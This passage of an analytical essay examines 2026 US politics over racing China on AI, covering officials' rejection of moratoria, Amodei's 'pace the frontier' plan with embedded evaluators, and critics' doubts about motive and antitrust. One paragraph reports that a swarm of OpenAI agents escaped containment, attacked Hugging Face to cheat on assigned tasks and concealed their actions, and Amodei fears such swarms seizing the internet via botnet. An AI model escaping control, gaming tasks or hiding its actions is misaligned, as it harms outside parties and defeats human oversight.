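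House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the executives' September appeal for a slower pace by telling CNN on 13 September that Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium". His reason was that "China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that losing the edge to China would have serious consequences "for every American family". But he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

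The two halves of Johnson's position are hard to reconcile. If American companies slowed down by choice, China would gain just as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to. Perhaps he expected that they would not slow down much, or perhaps he objected mainly to government control. Either way, he was using the race as a reason against legislation, as Abiri would predict, rather than treating racing as a duty that companies owe their country.

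Trump's version is the shortest. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that America is ahead of China and will stay there. Senator Jim Banks had been asked in March how to beat China, and he answered, "We have to win the AI race" (Sen. Banks's office, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026). The second reading predicts stock phrases like these. Neither man mentioned a risk from the technology in these remarks or said what would count as winning.

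The executives have not rejected the officials' premise. In his essay asking for a slower pace, Dario Amodei agreed with Bessent about the grave danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, but assumes in his writing on China that it will obey whichever government has it. This objection applies more strongly to Bessent, since a country wins nothing by building the system first if nobody can control it.

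### Who has to explain themselves

People who propose restraint in Washington now usually promise that it will not help China. Amodei limited his proposed slowdown to the length of the American lead. Amy Kremer, a Republican campaigner who wants stronger safeguards, asked for guardrails "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Abiri sets aside whether cooperation would be better and argues that deregulation fails to deliver the security its supporters promise.

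By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, these promises suggest a norm against falling behind. People who ignore it also risk disapproval. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded campaign group, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda effort.

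The inference is equally uncertain in this direction. A reformer who reassures senators about China may do so out of tact or a sincere fear of Chinese power, and neither requires a norm in favour of racing. Other audiences also expect builders to explain themselves. State lawmakers are restricting data centres at a record pace after years of offering tax breaks, and Pennsylvania now requires developers who seek state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. Although these measures concern electricity, water and noise rather than superintelligence, they mean that developers in Pennsylvania cannot get a state permit just by arguing that America must beat China.

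The race argument seems to have made racing most acceptable to national politicians. Most of the public still rejects fast development, and some people who build frontier models say openly that their companies are taking an unacceptable risk. An executive can therefore have to explain to researchers why the company is racing and, in the same week, explain to senators why it might stop.

### If the rivalry is real

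Bessent could reply that he is only describing the world. A pilot who says the plane must land because it is out of fuel has not made emergency landings normal. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), Ferguson thinks the contest with China largely explains why Washington has failed to regulate the companies, and that only an agreement between the two countries could make regulation possible. On this view, the American government would face the same constraint even if no lobbyist had ever mentioned China.

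Part of the race argument is clearly right. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is just 2.7%. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Even ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry over AI is inevitable for now.

But competing over AI is different from racing to superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading existing tools through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require.

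"The Chinese won't pause" is therefore probably true of AI in general, but nobody has tested it for superintelligence. An agreement that covered only superintelligence would require Beijing to give up something it has not made a priority, which should be easier than stopping AI development. But a Chinese company could reach superintelligence without a state plan, and the same training runs that improve ordinary products may lead there. An American president could reasonably worry about both possibilities, but they justify checking on China and negotiating with it rather than assuming it would refuse an agreement.

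Talking about a real constraint can also strengthen it. Transformer reports that when the American Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In September 2026, the Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the state-run *Global Times* concluded that the American appeal for a slower pace and the refusal of a moratorium both aimed to hold China back. One said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". A state-run newspaper is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but if they do believe this, American talk of dominance has made it harder for them to trust an American offer of restraint.

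### If officials are answering a stronger demand

In 2025, opponents of AI regulation asked Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which they said America needed in order to beat China. About sixteen months later, in September 2026, the same side was resisting a moratorium on AI itself, which Johnson rejected. Politicians seldom reject proposals that nobody is making, so his rejection suggests that racing had not become entirely normal.

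The timing of Bessent's remarks is consistent with this explanation. In June, before the executives' appeal, he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He did not use this point to answer people who wanted a pause until September, when prominent researchers and executives were calling for restraint. By October he was complaining of "alarmism" about AI, while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). His complaint suggests that he thought the alarm was spreading.

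But a demand can be strong without reflecting a norm. Officials also reject demands for lower taxes or higher tariffs, and those refusals don't show that anyone shares a standard of right conduct. Johnson's and Bessent's answers show that calls for restraint had become prominent enough to need a response, so probably not everyone takes racing for granted. We can't tell from the answers, though, whether the people who called for restraint would blame a company for refusing it or were simply afraid.

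### Racing and control

Most of this evidence concerns the rule against racing, and much of it counts against that rule. Bessent, Johnson and Trump all treated staying ahead of China as overriding any general duty to slow down. The Regulation Sacrifice also affects the rule about control, because governments and outside experts need tests and reports to find out whether a company can control what it builds. But someone can oppose a safety law and still agree that nobody should build a superintelligence that people cannot control. Johnson, for instance, prefers self-regulation, which leaves companies to follow the rule on their own.

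Bessent's record in 2026 shows how far someone can follow one of the two rules without following the other. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, while the American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing safeguards against misuse of the most powerful models. He never gave up that priority, but in a speech on 10 November he said that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

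Bessent thus came to publicly support a version of the rule about control while still rejecting the rule against racing. Trump was less willing to combine control with racing, and he seems to put the American lead first if the two conflict. He agreed to the alert system when he met Xi in September, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

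None of these officials discussed whether to rule out building superintelligence altogether, so their remarks are weak evidence about an outright ban. But their vocabulary may make such a ban harder to propose. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "superintelligence", or SI, and uses that name for its new dialogue with China. If people come to use the word for the whole technology, including the chatbots they already use at work, a campaigner who asks for a ban on superintelligence will seem to want to ban those too.

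## The executives' call of September 2026 for a slower pace

In September 2026, Bessent and Johnson resisted calls for restraint that came largely from inside the AI companies. Employees made these calls first, and by mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said that AI development should slow down. They still spoke of someone worse building it, but Amodei now cited China as a reason American companies could slow only so far.

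### From the employees' letter to a resignation

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and produce results faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down.

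John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction also wanted to establish common knowledge, but only about the danger. If AI researchers overestimate their rivals' readiness to race, as traders in the vaccine markets overestimated each other's selfishness, a thousand signatures help correct that mistake. But signing was fairly safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

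That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. They organised themselves without human direction and concealed what they were doing, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

The two leading companies at first drew different conclusions about their own pace. Axios (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough.

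On 6 September Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", the essay in which he called racing at all costs absurd. He expected AI to begin improving itself within a few years. In Mowshowitz's summary (*An Alien Mind*, 2026), his position was that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. On the same day OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

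Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people would need them as a defence against other dangerous AI. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk scare us") objected that this was ordinary arms-race reasoning. The commentator wrote that someone who argues both that they must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first claim. Pachocki's promise to hold back unilaterally partly answers this, but he left it to OpenAI to decide when that was necessary.

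Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic to avoid contributing to the race between the two companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Axios reported. He was accusing the companies of breaking a standard as well as predicting a disaster. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, thus accepting the criticism in the way Hart expected where a group has a rule.

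What Coxon and Hubinger said is better evidence of a norm than most of what the chief executives have said, because Coxon gave up a job to say it and Hubinger gained nothing obvious by agreeing. But their complaint was about racing towards a self-improving superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, so it supports the rules about racing and control. It doesn't show whether either would object to superintelligence that people could control. Hubinger also stayed at Anthropic and thought it was trying its best.

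### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. In it he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which worried him because a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

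He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models were far more informative, so even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

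1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like that of employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
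3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. Letting in evaluators could later allow rivals to check whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement to slow down, though it does not itself slow anyone down. In June the company had named the lack of verification as the main obstacle to a joint pause, so this step made its earlier offer more credible.

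For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

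He did not propose to halt training. Martin attributes the industry's preference for "pacing" over pausing to a "collective fatalism", the belief that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible. The replacement argument therefore remains a reason against a permanent halt, even among people who want to slow down.

### Who agreed

Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the same day that Altman had also backed the call. Leaders at Google agreed within 24 hours, according to Martin. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) names Hassabis among the executives the essay drew into discussion.

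Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that Amodei and Hassabis had already said at Davos in January that a slower pace would probably be better. Their language was firmer in September. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", and that every frontier company was obliged to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). If he meant pressure from other American companies, he was rejecting one of the industry's usual reasons for moving fast.

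Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, which was consistent with his dismissal of Musk's fears about AI ten years earlier. His opposition also shows that an executive could publicly decline to join, which makes the others' agreement a little more informative.

### How China became a limit on slowing down

Amodei kept the "someone worse" argument but now used it to limit how much companies should slow down. Near the start of the essay he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while "building it too fast is reckless". Later, in words that Shultz quotes, he wrote that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

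| | Amodei in January 2026 | Amodei in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI substantially | "Fundamentally untenable" | Necessary |
| Use of the lead over China | Build more carefully during part of it | Slow down, by no more than the lead |
| Agreement with autocracies | They would simply keep going | Worth attempting, beginning with narrow bans |

The idea of using a lead to be more careful was therefore not new. Amodei had also voiced the fear behind the limit before, when he told ChinaTalk that people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down were "absolutely correct". In September he thought American companies ought to slow down, but he used the same fear to say when a slowdown should end.

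This concedes a lot about the default. A company making the original "someone worse" argument can point to China whenever anyone asks why it is building so fast. On Amodei's new terms, China justifies full speed only once the American lead is gone. While the lead lasts, a company that uses none of it for safety needs another reason for its speed, and the presence of American rivals is now a reason to coordinate with them. Executives who made the argument earlier had rarely said when their exception would stop applying.

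The concession is about speed. Amodei wrote that self-improving AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", which is close to the rule about control, and he condemned a commercial "race to the bottom". But he also hoped that AI would cure most major diseases within ten years, and his proposal would not rule out building superintelligence. He defended conditional restraint, with one condition for American competitors and another for China.

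The Chinese condition could allow only a short delay. Suppose, for example, that American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans could stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16. Either way, they would gain eight months before China drew level, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If export controls slowed Chinese progress to three-quarters of full speed, the Americans could work at half speed for 32 months and gain 16.

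This helps explain why an essay about slowing down also includes a request that the US government not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. These export controls would allow a longer American slowdown. They would also make the third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with a country that was trying to hold it back.

The limit depends on what counts as a lead. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more AI at work in its factories, and that a lead on a test might disappear with the next release. In his view, a lead matters if it lets one side do something to the other that it couldn't do before. Until someone specifies the measure, a company that wants to speed up can choose the comparison in which China is closest. A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders might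 act against Taiwan or American AI projects if they thought an American advantage was about to become permanent.

Amodei gives little evidence that the Chinese builders would be worse. He wrote that they would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Shultz objects that he gave no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about these risks, and that American companies are plainly not preventing them. Amodei's essay supports the second objection, since the incident that alarmed him happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledged similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. Chinese companies may have had worse incidents and not disclosed them, but that claim would need evidence.

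He also had a reason that does not depend on carelessness. Even if Chinese projects avoided the alignment risks, he wrote, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Better safety work in China would not remove this worry, so the race argument would still support the "someone worse" argument. Amodei and Bessent agree on this reason but disagree about what to do, which Stimmer would call norm recognition. The norm, if it is one, is against falling behind China.

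### Doubts about the motive

If the executives believed what they wrote, they could have slowed down without waiting for anyone. ABC News observed that the leading companies could in theory do so at any time. Martin and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both give the usual answer, that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good reason not to stop altogether, but a weaker reason to refuse a delay of even a few weeks, especially for the leading company.

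*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning the race. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, because the government would impose on its rivals the tests and audits that Anthropic had already adopted.

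Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who had the same skills as Anthropic's staff but earned a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. If the pay were similar, much of the money would come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron.

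David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told the executives to "stop pretending" that their motive was purely altruistic and called the proposal regulatory capture, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The Chinese state-run newspaper reached the same conclusion. It reported that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that Amodei published the essay the day after the plans became public. One Chinese analyst suggested that the company could present any weakness in revenue growth as responsible leadership.

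That is possible, but AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, as Martin notes, so investors did not react as though a slowdown were good for business. A company about to sell shares would not normally want such a fall, even if its own shares were not yet trading.

Some of OpenAI's lobbying also seems inconsistent with the charge of regulatory capture. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If OpenAI wanted expensive audits to keep out smaller competitors, it should have welcomed these proposals. It may, however, have preferred a single federal standard to many state laws. Bores's complaint is still serious, because outside checks are the part of the plan that Altman had called a great idea.

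### Beijing and the antitrust problem

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance.

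The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang objected more specifically that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Huxiu's commentator had argued a few days earlier that for a country trying to catch up, slowing down means never catching up, and that international standards and audits would write the leaders' advantage into law. These writers have a national interest in the dispute, but a Chinese official could accept everything Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI and still refuse these terms, because a limit that protects the American lead would keep China behind.

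The second step raised a legal problem in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was then called. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal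 antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit made it riskier for the companies to agree publicly than it had looked on 12 September, and gave them a respectable reason not to act together. But antitrust law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, so it can't explain why a company that is worried about its own technology continues at full speed.

### What the companies promised and did

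Both companies promised to take the first step. ABC News reports that under Amodei's plan, the teams of evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

This access would cost the companies little money but could expose them to embarrassing findings. OpenAI probably would not have promised it so soon without Amodei's essay. Karpf's worry still applies, because the companies would be granting the access themselves. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

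OpenAI probably gave up more when it paused in August. According to Axios, the company had found that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. By pausing, it risked releasing models later than Anthropic while both were preparing to sell shares. But the pause came before Amodei's essay, so the September call can't have caused it. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked an outsider, so the company might have paused out of ordinary prudence.

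Any delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra by early September. According to the Global Times, the company claimed that no other model was as intelligent or as well aligned. Axios reported that the model made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Days later OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

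Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, and the company ruled out a sale in 2026. By the test that Karpf applied to Amodei, this counts in OpenAI's favour, although Karpf trusts Altman less. Postponing the sale means that OpenAI waits longer for new capital but faces less pressure from shareholders in the meantime. The delay does not by itself slow research, and a falling market for AI stocks may have made waiting more attractive.

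There is less sign of a sacrifice at Anthropic. In September, the Global Times cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had not paused or slowed its own work, and listed its commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. A company that expected to slow down for long would hesitate to commit to so much, although Anthropic could use some of that capacity for safety research and would need a great deal just to serve its customers. Anthropic also kept preparing to sell shares after OpenAI postponed its own sale.

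A company could keep its promise to pace development even while AI advanced faster than before. Altman expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it otherwise could be, because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. Outsiders cannot tell from the speed of progress alone whether OpenAI has slowed down, since they don't know how fast it would have gone otherwise. The embedded evaluators might be able to tell if they can see which models and training runs were ready and how long the company held them back.
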